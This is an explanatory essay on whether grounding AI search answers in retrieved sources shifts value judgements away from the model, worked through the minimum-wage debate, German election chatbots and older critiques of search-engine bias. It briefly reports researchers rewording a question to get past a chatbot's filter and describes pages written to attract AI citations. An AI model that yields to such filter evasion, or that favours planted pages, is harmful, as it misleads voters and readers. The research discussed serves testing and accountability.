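# Does grounding answers in retrieved sources reduce a model's influence over values?

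## How an answer is built from retrieved sources, and what influence over values means

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text to produce text. It can answer a question from what it learned in training or from documents retrieved when the question is asked. Basing an answer on supplied documents is called grounding. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds the documents and the model writes an answer from them. Most people encounter this through AI search, a public service that retrieves web pages, summarizes them and cites them. OpenAI's ChatGPT does this, and so do Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of some results pages. Google reports in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that AI Overviews reach more than 2.5 billion people a month.

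Developers ground answers mainly to make them accurate and current, but people also ask questions that accurate documents cannot settle. A model answering such a question from memory draws its value judgements from its training. If it answers from retrieved sources instead, the sources may supply those judgements, or the model's own judgements may still affect how the sources are found, ordered, cut and retold.

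### What documents can and cannot settle

"Should the minimum wage be raised?" is a convenient test case because it is still debated and heavily documented. After the November midterm elections, Stanton (2026) reported in *Jeffries says minimum wage must "be raised"* that the US federal minimum has been $7.25 an hour since 2009 and that 20 states still use it.

One part of the question, how a higher minimum wage would affect jobs and incomes, is factual. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, examined a bill to raise the federal minimum to $17 by July 2029. Its average estimate, in *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023), was that 0.7 million more workers would be jobless in 2029 and 0.4 million fewer people would be in poverty. These estimates are uncertain. In the notes to its online calculator, *How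 Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, the CBO explains that many studies find little or no effect on employment while many others find substantial losses. Still, more and better documents would help answer this part of the question.

The other part is the evaluative question of how much the lost jobs count against the reduced poverty. Members of two congressional committees read the same CBO report and weighed it in opposite ways. House Education and the Workforce Committee Democrats (2023), in *Scott: Up to 19 Million Workers will Get a Raise*, said that the benefits "far outweigh the potential costs", cited the 400,000 people lifted out of poverty and gave no figure for lost jobs. Senate HELP Committee Republicans, in *CBO: Democrats' $17 Minimum Wage Bill to Cost 1.4 Million American Jobs*, led with a job-loss figure twice the CBO's average estimate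 and left out the fall in poverty. A system that retrieves both statements can accurately report that each side holds its view, but neither statement establishes which weighting is right.

Collecting more opinions doesn't close the gap. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) argue that uncertainty reflects ignorance on a factual question but real disagreement on a question about opinion. As a system retrieves more documents, its probabilities should therefore converge on a single true state in the first case and on the distribution of people's views in the second. That distribution is a good target for a system asked what small business owners think of tax policy. For a "should" question, it only adds the fact of how many people favour each weighting, and a majority can be wrong. Documents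 can also supply arguments, and good ones may well change a careful reader's mind, but somebody still has to judge which arguments are good.

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) surveyed labour economists at 40 leading US research universities for *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*. They asked for views on policy, numerical estimates of economic effects, and, separately, values concerning redistribution, efficiency against equity, and social against individual responsibility. A score built from the values answers accounted for about 51% of the variation in support for a higher minimum wage, while the economists' estimates of teenage job losses accounted for 2.5%. The sample was small (65 replies, a 39% response rate), and teenage job loss was the only effect of the minimum wage they were asked to estimate, so the values score may partly reflect other factual beliefs.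 Even with a generous allowance for that, much of the disagreement among experts who know the literature comes from their values, which the literature does not contain.

The parts are not completely separate, either, because somebody has to decide which effects belong in the answer. The CBO also estimated that deficits would increase by $46 billion over ten years and that prices would rise. An answer that covers only jobs and poverty implies that the other effects are minor, even if every statement in it is true.

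### From the question to the cited answer

The first choice is whether to search. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, and users can also select search themselves. An employer can turn search off for its staff, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. Google shows an AI Overview only when its systems determine that one would add to the ordinary results. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) gives a median of nine links per query for AI Overviews and zero for one configuration of OpenAI's GPT. A product with a search function may therefore answer the minimum-wage question from training alone.

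If the system searches, it often doesn't send the user's own words. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model usually converts the question, together with any personal information about the user, into several search queries. Google calls its version "query fan-out" and gives the example of a lawn full of weeds, for which the model might generate one query about the best herbicides and another about removing weeds without chemicals. Even for a question about weeds, the queries reflect different ideas of a good outcome.

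The minimum-wage question leaves the model to fill in where the wage would be raised, to what level, and by when. *Map compares US states' minimum wage as changes proposed* (Hooson, 2026) describes a Texas bill for $15 and a federal bill for $25 by 2031 for large employers and by 2038 for others. A query about job losses at $25 will bring back different literature from a query about poverty at $15. The user's history can also affect the query. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and their saved preferences turn the request into a search for vegan ones. A saved remark about running a small restaurant could plausibly affect a minimum-wage query in the same way.

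The wording of a query affects which documents the retriever, the component that finds and orders them, returns. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) built a collection of news articles with equal numbers from the left and the right on each story. They then had a model write pairs of queries that shared a story and a theme but leaned in opposite directions. In one pair, about an earlier CBO report on a $10.10 minimum wage, the left-leaning query was whether the raise was a fair way to reduce inequality, and the right-leaning query was whether it distributed job losses unfairly. Across the whole set, all six retrievers tended to return articles that shared the query's lean. The experiment used queries as a partisan might type them, and did not test the rewrites of any commercial service. But a retriever receives only text, so a slanted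 rewrite by a model should have much the same effect as a slanted question from a user.

The retriever can find only what is in its corpus, the collection of documents open to it. A company that builds an assistant on its own files chooses the corpus itself. On the open web, publishers and search companies share the choice. A website must allow OpenAI's crawler to be eligible for ChatGPT's results, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* says that some news publishers also supply content directly. Google has begun testing a setting, first with some website owners in the UK, that lets a site withdraw from AI answers but stay in ordinary search. If enough business newspapers used it, the minimum-wage answer would draw on a different set of newspapers because of the publishers' decisions rather than a model's.

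Ranking then determines which of the eligible pages the model reads. Google uses its core search ranking systems for this and lets users name preferred sources. ChatGPT may send its queries to outside search providers. Many other systems use an embedder, a retriever that compares texts as numerical vectors. Agrawal and colleagues point out that an article for a higher minimum wage and an article against it can use nearly the same vocabulary, so their vectors lie close together and a filter meant to remove repetition may discard one of them. They also surveyed 36 benchmarks for RAG systems and found only one that addresses the synthesis of opinions, so engineers tune these systems against tests designed mostly for questions with a correct answer.

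Most pages reach the model only in part. The system that Mochizuki and colleagues describe extracts and summarizes the content of each source before the final answer is written. Other systems cut documents into pieces of fixed length; Agrawal and colleagues used pieces of 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) with a 15% overlap. The developer sets the length, and the retriever or the model picks the piece. In the CBO report, the figure of 0.7 million jobless is at the end of the first page, and the figure of 0.4 million leaving poverty is at the top of the second. A cut at the page break would separate them, and a system that retrieved only one would have an excerpt that is accurate and comes from a nonpartisan agency but supports one party's press release.

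The model then writes the answer, choosing which finding comes first, whether to describe a figure of 0.7 million people as "modest" or "massive", whether to express it as 0.4% of the workforce instead, and whether to end with a recommendation. The developer shapes these choices through training and standing instructions, and the user can override some of them by asking for a verdict.

The last part of the process is citation. Mochizuki and colleagues treat the answer as a series of sentences, each with its own set of cited sources, which may be empty. Google's models search for more supporting pages while generating the response, so some links may lead to pages found to support a claim rather than to the claim's origin. Whether a cited page supports the sentence (citation correctness) is a separate question from whether the model relied on that page (citation faithfulness).

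### Three measures of influence

Because so many contributors shape an answer, "the model's influence over values" can mean several things, and studies with seemingly conflicting results sometimes measure different kinds of influence.

One is the judgement left to the model, meaning how many of the evaluative choices above it makes and how much those choices affect the answer. An experimenter could estimate this by giving another model the same question and documents and measuring how much the answer on the minimum wage changes. If the answer hardly changes, little was left to the model's judgement.

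Another is the slant of the answers, a systematic tilt in stance across many of them. Measuring slant requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline is open to dispute. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) sorts material on US political issues into five categories, from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic, and uses equal shares of 20% each as its baseline. By that standard, ChatGPT over-represented the moderately Democratic category by 14 percentage points and the moderately Republican one by about 8, and under-represented both strongly partisan categories. The figures are rough because they rest on only four or five queries per chatbot. Someone who thought answers should mirror public opinion, or the views of labour economists, would use different shares and could find a different slant in the same material.

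The third measure is the change in readers' views. To measure it, an experimenter randomly assigns people to see one answer, a different answer, or no answer, then compares their views afterwards.

A model's discretion, the slant of its answers and their effect on readers can move in opposite directions. Suppose a trade union builds an assistant that retrieves only the union's own policy papers and must stick closely to them. The model has almost no discretion, yet nearly every answer on the minimum wage will favour a raise. The readers, mostly members, may not change their views at all, because they already agreed. A model that searches the open web and is told to set out the best case on each side has much more discretion, since it must judge what counts as a side and which case is best. The slant of its answers may be close to zero, but they could still change many readers' views if those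 readers had only ever heard one case. A designer who reports that grounding has "reduced bias" in either system has described only one of these three measures.

### Reduced compared with what?

Whether grounding reduces influence also depends on what it is compared with. The narrowest comparison is with the same model answering the same question from memory. This isolates what the documents contribute, and it suits anyone worried about opinions the model picked up in training. Researchers can run the comparison cleanly if they confirm that search is off in one condition and that the model uses it in the other.

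AI search can also be compared with an ordinary list of search results. The search company ranks that list, so it isn't neutral, but the user chooses what to open and weighs what they read. In AI search, a model does much of that work. The model can therefore have less to judge than when it answers from memory, but more than when the user gets a page of links. The sources usually change too. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites an audit of 11,500 queries in which Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Google's assistant Gemini had an average overlap in sources below 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. If people who read the summary and people who use the list then differ in their opinions, the cause may be the different sources rather than the summarizing.

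The broadest comparison is between using AI search and using no tool. Without a tool, a person wondering about the minimum wage would rely on a newspaper, a colleague or what they already believed. This comparison is relevant to AI search's total effect on public opinion, but it is the least informative about grounding, because any persuasive text might have had the same effect.

The available studies all measure policy views and attitudes, which are only proxies for values. A reader who learns of the CBO's estimate that a $17 minimum wage would put 0.7 million people out of work may stop supporting it but care about workers as much as before. Another may come to care less about equality but still support the raise for the sake of local shops. Fuchs and colleagues surveyed economists and found that the median correlation between a values answer and a policy opinion was 0.53 among labour economists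 and 0.35 among specialists in public economics, so policy opinions are a loose guide to values.

Some would say the two can't be told apart, because a person who thinks redistribution is very costly will tend to put a low value on equality, and that professed value is then just a more general policy view. Fuchs and colleagues were not persuaded, partly because answers to the values questions were much more consistent with one another than opinions on different policies were, though they conceded that they could not devise a decisive test. Their survey still suggests a better approach than asking a single policy question. An experimenter could ask readers of an AI answer how many jobs they think a raise would eliminate, how they weigh lost jobs against reduced poverty, and whether they support the raise, and then see which of the three responses changed.

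## The case that grounding moves value judgements out of the model

The case for grounding is mainly that it leaves the model less to judge. A model that answers from documents doesn't have to decide whether the minimum wage should rise. It can report who thinks so and why, readers can check the report, and anyone who objects to the documents can argue for different ones. The makers of German election chatbots come closest to holding this view fully. The makers of one, WAHLWEISE, promise on its website: "It does not judge, it does not influence" (quoted in Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025, *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*). The large AI developers promise less, and their promises resemble a rule that Wikipedia has long applied to its editors.

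### Reporting an opinion instead of giving one

Wikipedia (2009) advised editors not to write that the Beatles were the greatest band ever. They could write that Rolling Stone magazine said so, and cite the issue, because such a sentence "asserts the fact that an opinion exists". Moral and political claims can be attributed in the same way. Two people can read everything about X and still differ in their judgement of whether it is wrong, but whether A holds that X is wrong is a fact about A that they can settle by looking up what A wrote.

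If a model writes that the minimum wage should go up because the benefits outweigh the costs, it is giving its own verdict. It could instead report that Democrats on the House education committee say the benefits "far outweigh the potential costs", which a reader can check against the committee's press release in a minute. An opponent of the raise can accept that report as accurate without agreeing that the wage should go up. This is a large advantage for a service whose users hold all kinds of political views.

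OpenAI counts it as a kind of bias when a model presents political opinions as its own instead of as somebody else's. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that this was among the three most common of the five kinds of bias it scored in OpenAI's models, using about 500 prompts on 100 topics. OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the core idea of an earlier edition's section on objectivity as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance", which is very similar to Wikipedia's policy.

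Anthropic's rules for political topics put less weight on sources. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's model Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms where possible, and give the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* adds that answers should help people "reach their own conclusions". A model could meet these standards from memory, so they support withholding a verdict more than they support the idea that sources reduce the model's influence.

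Editors who attribute opinions to sources still have to decide which claims are opinions. Wikipedia's editors could state as fact that the Beatles had many songs in the UK charts. The claim that "a $17 minimum wage would cost jobs" is harder to handle. The Congressional Budget Office's average estimate supports it, but many studies find little or no effect. Stating it as fact takes a side among economists, while attributing it to "critics of the raise" makes a nonpartisan estimate look like a partisan opinion.

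Somebody also has to choose whose views to quote. An answer that quotes only the House Democrats, or only the Senate Republicans, can be accurate and still slanted. Wikipedia's policy therefore required attribution to reflect how much support each view has. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, prefers the draft he wrote in 2002, under which an article should not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". Under the later policy, articles should proportionately represent the significant views that reliable sources have published. Attributing views to sources doesn't settle which of these rival standards of balance to use.

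OpenAI doesn't treat attribution as sufficient either. It counts one-sided coverage as a separate kind of bias, and accepts that bias can appear "even when individual facts are correct". But it left web search out of its bias test because search "involves separate systems for retrieval and source selection". The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than their predecessors', but that result doesn't cover whom ChatGPT quotes when it searches.

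The best version of the argument from attribution is therefore a modest one. Attribution replaces the question of who is right with the question of whose view belongs in the answer. People who will never agree on who is right might still agree in advance on a rule for which views to include.

### Sources that somebody can replace

No one can trace a model's leaning on the minimum wage to a particular page in its training data. To change the leaning itself, a developer has to train the model further. Anthropic, for example, rewards Claude during training for responses that reflect chosen values and traits. Users and critics have no direct part in that training.

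Documents are much easier to change than a model's training. WAHLWEISE started in 2024 with state elections in Saxony, Thuringia and Brandenburg, and by February 2025 it was answering questions about the federal election. Five students, three of them at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), built its competitor wahl.chat, according to TUM's *Wahl.chat*. They had no say in how OpenAI trained GPT-4o, which writes the answers, but they could choose which party documents to give it.

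A critic who thinks the CBO's minimum wage report is out of date can name a better study. The operator can add it that afternoon, and the next answer may be different. This only works if the critic can reach somebody who controls the corpus and the model follows the new study. A union member can complain to the union about its assistant, but a reader of AI search who disputes a page usually can't get it removed from other people's answers. Some controlled tests have found that measured slant falls when researchers add retrieval, which is what the argument predicts.

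A corpus can also hold more viewpoints than a model's default answer. It could include both committees, the labour economists and a restaurant owners' association. A large model has probably learned all of these positions in training and can argue any of them on request, which reduces this advantage. But outsiders can still count the sources from each group in a corpus, and each side makes its case in its own words.

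Those words also have authors who can be held responsible for them. The House Democrats' statement gave no figure for lost jobs. If an AI answer quotes it under their name, the omission is theirs, and their opponents can hold it against them at the next election. It's much less clear whom to blame when a model answers from memory and leaves the figure out.

But responsibility for a claim moves to the named author only if the author made that claim. Dormuth and colleagues got the chatbot WAHLWEISE to name the FDP, Germany's free-market liberal party, as the party most likely to share the values of a group banned in Germany as right-wing extremist. The answer cited the "liberal and cosmopolitan attitude" of both. The researchers had worded the question to get around the chatbot's filter, so few ordinary voters would have seen such an answer. Still, a reader who trusted it would have blamed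 the FDP for a link the chatbot had made up.

### A chatbot that answers from party manifestos

The favourable view is most plausible with a closed corpus chosen by a public rule. Rival parties can accept a rule like "use what each party has published" before they know what answers it will produce. Before Germany's federal election of February 2025, wahl.chat came close to this arrangement. Voters picked one or more parties and asked what they would do about an issue such as education, and the answer drew on the parties' election programmes, as the developers told Euronews (2025). The site's guidelines required answers to rest on programme excerpts, present positions without evaluating them, and link to the sources. The developers also published the code.

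The design also leaves the final weighing to the voter. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) instead gave Google's Gemini a table of German voters' positions on taxes and social services, immigration and climate, with how important each issue was to each voter, and told it to write one party's name "and nothing else". This left Gemini to weigh a preference for lower taxes against a preference for climate protection.

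Dormuth and colleagues could check wahl.chat's answers against the parties' stated positions because Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education records those positions in the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire. Each party marks every statement "agree", "neutral" or "disagree". The 2025 edition had 38 statements, including one that the minimum wage should rise to 15 euros by 2026. They asked wahl.chat for five parties' positions on each statement, wording each question two ways. Its answers differed from the parties' own in 25% of cases. In 5.53%, or about 21 of 380 answers, it gave the opposite of the party's position. WAHLWEISE's answers differed from the parties' own in 54% of cases.

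Some of these mismatches aren't errors. WAHLWEISE's co-founder Martin Schiele told heise online's *Electorally* that the manifestos didn't always contain a concrete answer to the Wahl-O-Mat's questions. A chatbot that correctly reports that a manifesto contains no clear position would count as wrong if the party had ticked "agree". But WAHLWEISE also wrongly reported that the Social Democrats had no clear position on military aid to Ukraine, which their manifesto explicitly supported.

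The pattern of mismatches suggests that GPT-4o's own leaning did not replace the parties' positions in wahl.chat. When the researchers pressed the model for its own views on the 38 statements, it agreed with the Greens about 80% of the time and with the right-wing AfD, its least favoured party, about 27%. Yet the AfD had the fewest mismatches (21%) and the Greens the most (32%), the opposite of what we would expect if the model had been substituting its own views. Outright reversals were most common for the centre-right CDU and the FDP, but there were only about six for each, too few to support a firm conclusion.

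The model still had plenty of room for interpretation where the manifestos were vague. When asked whether the Greens wanted to abolish the EU's higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, wahl.chat inferred from related passages that they were probably against it. Two days later, it answered the same question by saying that the materials contained no explicit position. Both answers are defensible, but they would give a voter different impressions of the party. WAHLWEISE was more erratic. When the researchers changed the question from a choice of three positions to a plain "agree or not", 99 of its 190 answers moved from agreement or neutrality to disagreement, even though the manifestos had not changed.

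Links let readers check an AI's answers, but few readers open them. A journalist, a rival party or a university team can check on everyone's behalf, as happened here within two weeks of the Wahl-O-Mat's release. This works well for a newspaper because every reader gets the same article, but a chatbot's answers vary. When the team repeated some questions a few days later, they could not reproduce all of their results, particularly for wahl.chat. An outside check can therefore estimate how often a chatbot is wrong, but only the voter can check the particular answer they received.

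The corpus was also not completely closed. Manifestos can establish which parties want a 15-euro minimum wage, but they are not a reliable source on whether it would reduce employment, and a rule against evaluating the parties' claims prevents the chatbot from making that judgement itself. The developers partly addressed this by adding Perplexity, an AI search service that draws on news sites and other online sources. TUM's *wahl.chat* also describes a comparison of parties' statements with their votes in parliament. Both additions make the chatbot more useful to voters, but when Perplexity searches the web, the model's sources are no longer limited to the parties' own publications.

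## The case that grounding hides value judgements or hands them to others

Unlike a chatbot confined to party manifestos, most AI search tools search the open web, where thousands of pages discuss the minimum wage and an answer may draw on ten. Two objections to grounding concern the choice of those ten. The concealment objection is that the system still makes value judgements when it selects sources, but they look like judgements about relevance. The handover objection is that the judgements pass to whoever controls what the system finds: search companies, publishers, and anyone with the skill or money to get a page cited. Critics raised both objections about search engines in 2000, and a sociologist had described something very similar in a newsroom in 1972.

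### What counts as relevant

In *Shaping the Web*, Introna and Nissenbaum (2000) argued that search engines raise political as well as technical issues. They found that the engines systematically left out some kinds of website and gave prominence to others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident, so a slant can arise even when nobody intends it.

In *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism* (2006), the law professor Eric Goldman describes how this could happen with PageRank, Google's measure of a site's popularity. PageRank treated each link to a site as a vote and gave more weight to votes from popular sites. Organisations with marketing budgets attracted links, ranked higher, became better known and attracted more links. This could favour a national restaurant association over a group of cleaners paid $7.25 an hour, even if nobody at Google had a view on the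 minimum wage. The size of the effect was already disputed, and Goldman also cites research suggesting that search engines sent more traffic than expected to less popular sites.

The concealment objection needs three premises: selection is unavoidable, relevance is not neutral, and citations lend authority to whoever chose them.

Almost nobody disputes that selection is unavoidable. A search engine that declines to judge still selects. The technology blog The Technium presents the argument that an engine with no values of its own would copy the biases of the web, which is heavily commercial and full of spam.

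The premise about relevance is true of some questions but not others. If someone asks what the federal minimum wage is, a page that gives the current figure is relevant, whatever anyone's politics. If someone asks whether it should rise, a page is relevant when it bears on something that matters to the decision, and people disagree about what matters. A study of teenage employment, a report on rents and a restaurant owner's account of closing down are all on topic, and a ranking has to put one of them first. It could go by popularity, expertise, recency or even-handedness. *Did You Find It on the Internet?*, an essay on the ethics of ranking, points out that such principles often conflict and lead to incompatible results.

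Engineers have to choose which factors a search engine uses to rank results and how much each one counts. According to Goldman, these choices express a judgement about what makes content valuable. Search companies then inspect the results by hand and adjust the ranking formula if they dislike them.

Still, a value judgement about ranking need not be a judgement about the minimum wage. Preferring recent pages is a value judgement, but it might not change the proportions of pages for and against a raise. The premise establishes that a slant could enter through relevance, but we can find out whether one does, and in which direction, only by measuring.

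### Getting somebody else to say it

Journalism illustrates the idea that citations lend authority to the person who selects them. In *La objetividad como ritual estratégico*, the Spanish translation of her 1972 article, the sociologist Gaye Tuchman describes observing reporters at a city newspaper with a circulation of about 250,000. They faced deadlines, libel suits and angry editors, and protected themselves by following procedures, including quotation, that they could point to as proof of objectivity.

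A reporter at the paper was covering a visit to a federal prosecutor by a group protesting the killing of Black students in Orangeburg, South Carolina. He asked a minister in the group for his reaction to the prosecutor's conduct. When the minister gave a long, measured reply, the reporter asked whether he was, in short, dissatisfied. The minister said the prosecutor had been needlessly harsh, then settled on a stronger word, cruelty. The reporter later explained that he had interviewed the minister specifically to get such a statement, so that he would not have to call the prosecutor cruel himself.

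Every word of the resulting article could be accurate and correctly attributed, but the reporter still used judgement in deciding whom to ask, what to ask next and when to stop. A model could do much the same by searching for "is $7.25 a poverty wage" and quoting the first campaigner who agrees. It could do this without the reporter's motive or any plan, because a leaning picked up in training could affect its choice of query or quotation.

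Another reporter sympathised with a march against the military draft and knew his editors did not. He put as many phrases as he could in quotation marks, including the description of the march as incredibly successful. This got his opinion past his editors, whose job was to catch opinion in news copy. They praised his work and kept sending him to demonstrations.

Tuchman also describes what happens when reporters quote both sides. A senator says that the United States is behind the Soviet Union in building a certain missile. The reporter can't check the claim before the deadline, but he can report as fact that the senator made it, so he prints it and quotes a defence secretary who says the opposite. Soon he is also quoting a general, a peace campaigner and a government spokesman. He has favoured no party, but a reader who wanted to know about the missiles has five claims and no help in choosing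 between them. An answer that pairs the two congressional committees' statements on the minimum wage has the same weakness, because a reader would learn more from the Congressional Budget Office estimate that both statements describe.

The one choice a reporter can't attribute to anybody else is what to put first. The reporter who covered the march led with the size of the crowd. When a rival paper led with a violent incident, he called it biased, because all but two or three of the thousands present had been peaceful. The rival's editors would presumably have said the incident was the most newsworthy fact. In an AI answer, a citation can show where the job-loss estimate came from, but it can't justify putting that estimate ahead of the fall in poverty.

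Tuchman called these procedures a "strategic ritual", meaning a routine that protects the people who follow it and may have little to do with the goal it is supposed to serve. She added that a ritual can still be the best method anyone knows. Her evidence is ten stories, nine of them from one newspaper, so it shows how quotation can carry a reporter's opinion but not how often it does. She did not measure the effect on readers, and she wrote that researchers had barely studied whether such procedures make news more credible. The premise about authority was therefore a reasonable guess about readers, supported by observation of editors.

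Her examples also help to expose a gap in the concealment objection. Judgement may remain after grounding, but not necessarily as much as before. The reporter could print an accusation of cruelty only because he found a minister willing to make one. If everyone in the group had defended the prosecutor, he would have had to drop the accusation or make it in his own words. Sources limit what a writer can say through them, and a smaller set of sources limits it more. In a corpus of five manifestos, a model may find nobody who holds the view it would otherwise express. On the open web, someone has expressed nearly every view, so a model free to choose its sources can usually find a respectable author for whatever it was going to write.

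### A bias that people want

Goldman accepts that search engines are biased and thinks this is mostly good. He argues that search companies are media companies and, like newspapers, have to exercise editorial control. Without it, spammers and fraudsters would overrun the results. He thinks the problem is that people believe automation makes the results neutral, which the companies encouraged them to believe.

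Search companies' defenders agree with their critics that ranking involves judgement, although the companies have suggested otherwise to the public. Google told the public on its help pages that its results were completely automated and that nobody picked them by hand. But when a website called KinderStart sued over its ranking, Google objected that the plaintiff wanted judges to have the final say over an "editorial process". Volokh and Falk (2012) later argued in *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* that the First Amendment fully protects such choices, including those made with the help of algorithms.

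They disagree about whether it needs correcting. Goldman argues that competition limits how far any company can indulge its preferences, because people who get poor results can try another search engine in seconds. Introna and Nissenbaum doubted that the market was an acceptable remedy, and on questions of value they seem right. A person looking for a plumber soon finds out if the results are bad, but a person asking about the minimum wage may not know that the answer left out the studies finding no effect on jobs. If the slant matches what they already think, they may even find the answer especially good. Goldman concedes part of this when he writes that "searchers may never consider what results they are not seeing".

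He also expected personalized results to remove most of the problem, because a search would no longer have a single winner. That would help a small website looking for an audience, but it does less for someone weighing a political question, who may get a ranking fitted to their own past clicks rather than the majority's. Personalization also makes a slant harder for outsiders to find, since they can no longer assume that everyone sees the page they are checking.

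His objection to regulation is a bigger problem for the critics. Anyone who wants to correct a ranking needs a view of what people should see, and he asks, "What makes one bias better than the other?" A rule that gives half the minimum-wage sources to each side has to be justified, and so does a rule that follows the balance of published research. But this is an argument for leaving the judgement with the search company. It doesn't support the claim that grounding removes judgement, and a company that adopted it would have to stop calling its answers neutral.

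### Who receives the judgement

If a model used only the pages its search returned and added nothing of its own, it would have little to hide, but the objection that grounding hands value judgements to others would apply in full, because whoever determined those pages would have determined the answer. The two objections tend to trade off in this way because following sources more closely moves influence from the model to the people who determine what the sources say and which ones it sees.

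Grounding hands value judgements to search companies first. Goldman reports that Google dropped a white supremacist site from Google News as hate content, although it said it chose news sources without regard to political viewpoint. Most people would approve of the decision, but it was still a value judgement of a kind Google said it did not make.

Some of this influence also goes to publishers and officials, especially if a system favours reliable sources. Tuchman's journalists assumed that people at the head of an institution knew more than others and that claims that contradicted common sense needed extra proof. In 1968 an editor struck out a political reporter's statement that President Johnson had done badly in the New Hampshire primary, reasoning that a sitting president controls his party and an obscure senator could hardly threaten him. Johnson withdrew from the race that month. The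 Hearst news service responded furiously when a young John F. Kennedy correctly predicted that Churchill would lose the 1945 election. Preferring established sources will usually improve the facts in an answer, but on a question like the minimum wage it also brings in those sources' idea of which positions are sensible.

Outsiders can also influence which sources are retrieved. In the early 2000s many websites linked to George W. Bush's official page with the words "miserable failure", and for some time it was the first result for that phrase on Google and Yahoo. The modern counterpart is a page written for AI systems to cite. A trade association that wanted to influence answers on the minimum wage could publish a clear, well-formatted page of questions and answers, and a poorly funded opponent might have no comparable page.

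Whether it is a loss to hand value judgements to sources depends on who would otherwise make them. Someone who worries that a few AI developers will spread the same values to a billion users might welcome a system that passes influence to thousands of newspapers, charities, universities and fringe writers. The system is less appealing if in practice it relies on one company's index and a few dozen publishers, because a small group would still hold the influence, and it would not be the group responsible for the model.

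Defenders of grounding can reply that a selection of sources is easier to contest than a model's training. Goldman's account of search suggests that this is true but a smaller advantage than it sounds. Search companies kept their ranking formulas secret, partly to keep spammers from exploiting them. By July 2006 he could list at least five lawsuits in which plaintiffs asked American judges to reorder search results, and a judge had just dismissed KinderStart's. Citations also give only a partial view, since they show which pages the system used but not which ones it passed over. Critics can, however, run the search themselves and find a good study that the answer left out. They have no equivalent way to find what is missing from a model's training, so a selection of sources is still easier to contest, though mainly for people with the time to search.

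### One answer or ten links

A written answer can hide the choice of sources more thoroughly than a list of links does. Someone who searches for the minimum wage and gets ten links can see ten headlines and their publishers, and may notice that two of them contradict each other. If a model writes a single answer from the same ten pages, the reader learns of a disagreement between them only if the model mentions it, and cannot tell whether the model left a page out.

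*Does Google shape what we know?* includes a reply to Introna and Nissenbaum that search engines only channel people's attention, while other media supply the content. That was a fair description of a page of links, but this older defence doesn't apply to AI search, which also writes what people read.

Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral researcher in Australia, analysed more than 17,000 Google search results gathered there between April and June 2025. According to the ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026), nearly half of the political and news searches produced an AI Overview. Searches about political issues tended to get the fuller explanations, often without prominent links beside the text, so readers would have had more claims to check but few sources at hand. Google may have changed the layout since. For some searches, mostly about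 political figures and sensitive subjects, Google displayed only a notice that no AI Overview was available. It didn't say whether this was because of a technical fault, a lack of good sources or a decision not to provide one. Two decades earlier, when Google removed pages after a legal demand from the Church of Scientology, it stated below the results how many it had removed and linked to the complaint.

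The comparison is unfair to AI search when it assumes that readers study the whole list of results. In research that Goldman cites, the top result received 42% of clicks and the second 8%. When the researchers swapped the two pages, the one now on top received 34%, so most of the advantage came from position. A person who opens only the top result on the minimum wage gets one author's case. An AI Overview typically links to several pages, so it might give that person more points of view than they would have found on their own.

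Lists of search results have always involved some editing too. Search engines write or extract the descriptions under the links, and by 2006 a web publisher had sued Google for allegedly misdescribing a site. A good summary can also explain things a list can't, such as that economists disagree about job losses, or that two pages with opposite headlines rely on the same report. The reader can then ask a follow-up question about a side the summary neglected. Much therefore depends on whether summaries actually do these things, and on how many links their readers would otherwise have opened.

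### Where the views part

Supporters and critics of grounding agree that somebody chooses the sources. Most of what divides them comes down to seven questions.

1. Do answers follow the retrieved documents? If a model reaches the same verdict on the minimum wage whatever it reads, grounding has not displaced its own leaning. If the verdict changes with the documents, influence has moved to whoever selects them.
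2. Which sources do systems choose? The handover objection is much more serious if a few companies, or pages written to attract citations, supply most of the material.
3. What does summarizing add or remove? A model could draw on a balanced set of pages and still tilt the answer through what it stresses, omits and puts first.
4. Are the citations faithful? A model that settles on a claim and then looks for a page to support it is doing what Tuchman's reporter did with the minister.
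5. Do readers check? The claim that people can contest a visible selection needs somebody to look at it.
6. Do opinions move? The concealment objection assumes that cited answers persuade people, perhaps more than uncited ones would. A slanted answer that changes nobody's mind is still a bad answer, but it is a smaller problem.
7. Can anyone define balance? This is only partly a factual question. Researchers can find out whether people with opposed politics would accept the same rule for choosing sources. If they would not, Goldman's question about what makes one bias better than another applies to every attempt to measure slant, including those of the critics.

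## Do answers follow the retrieved documents or the model's own leaning?

In controlled tests, answers to contested questions usually move towards whatever documents the experimenters supply. How far they move varies a lot between models and depends on how the developer tells the model to use the documents. Retrieval therefore replaces some of the model's slant with the documents' slant rather than lowering slant in general, and it can make a model look either more or less partisan.

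### One document and a forced choice

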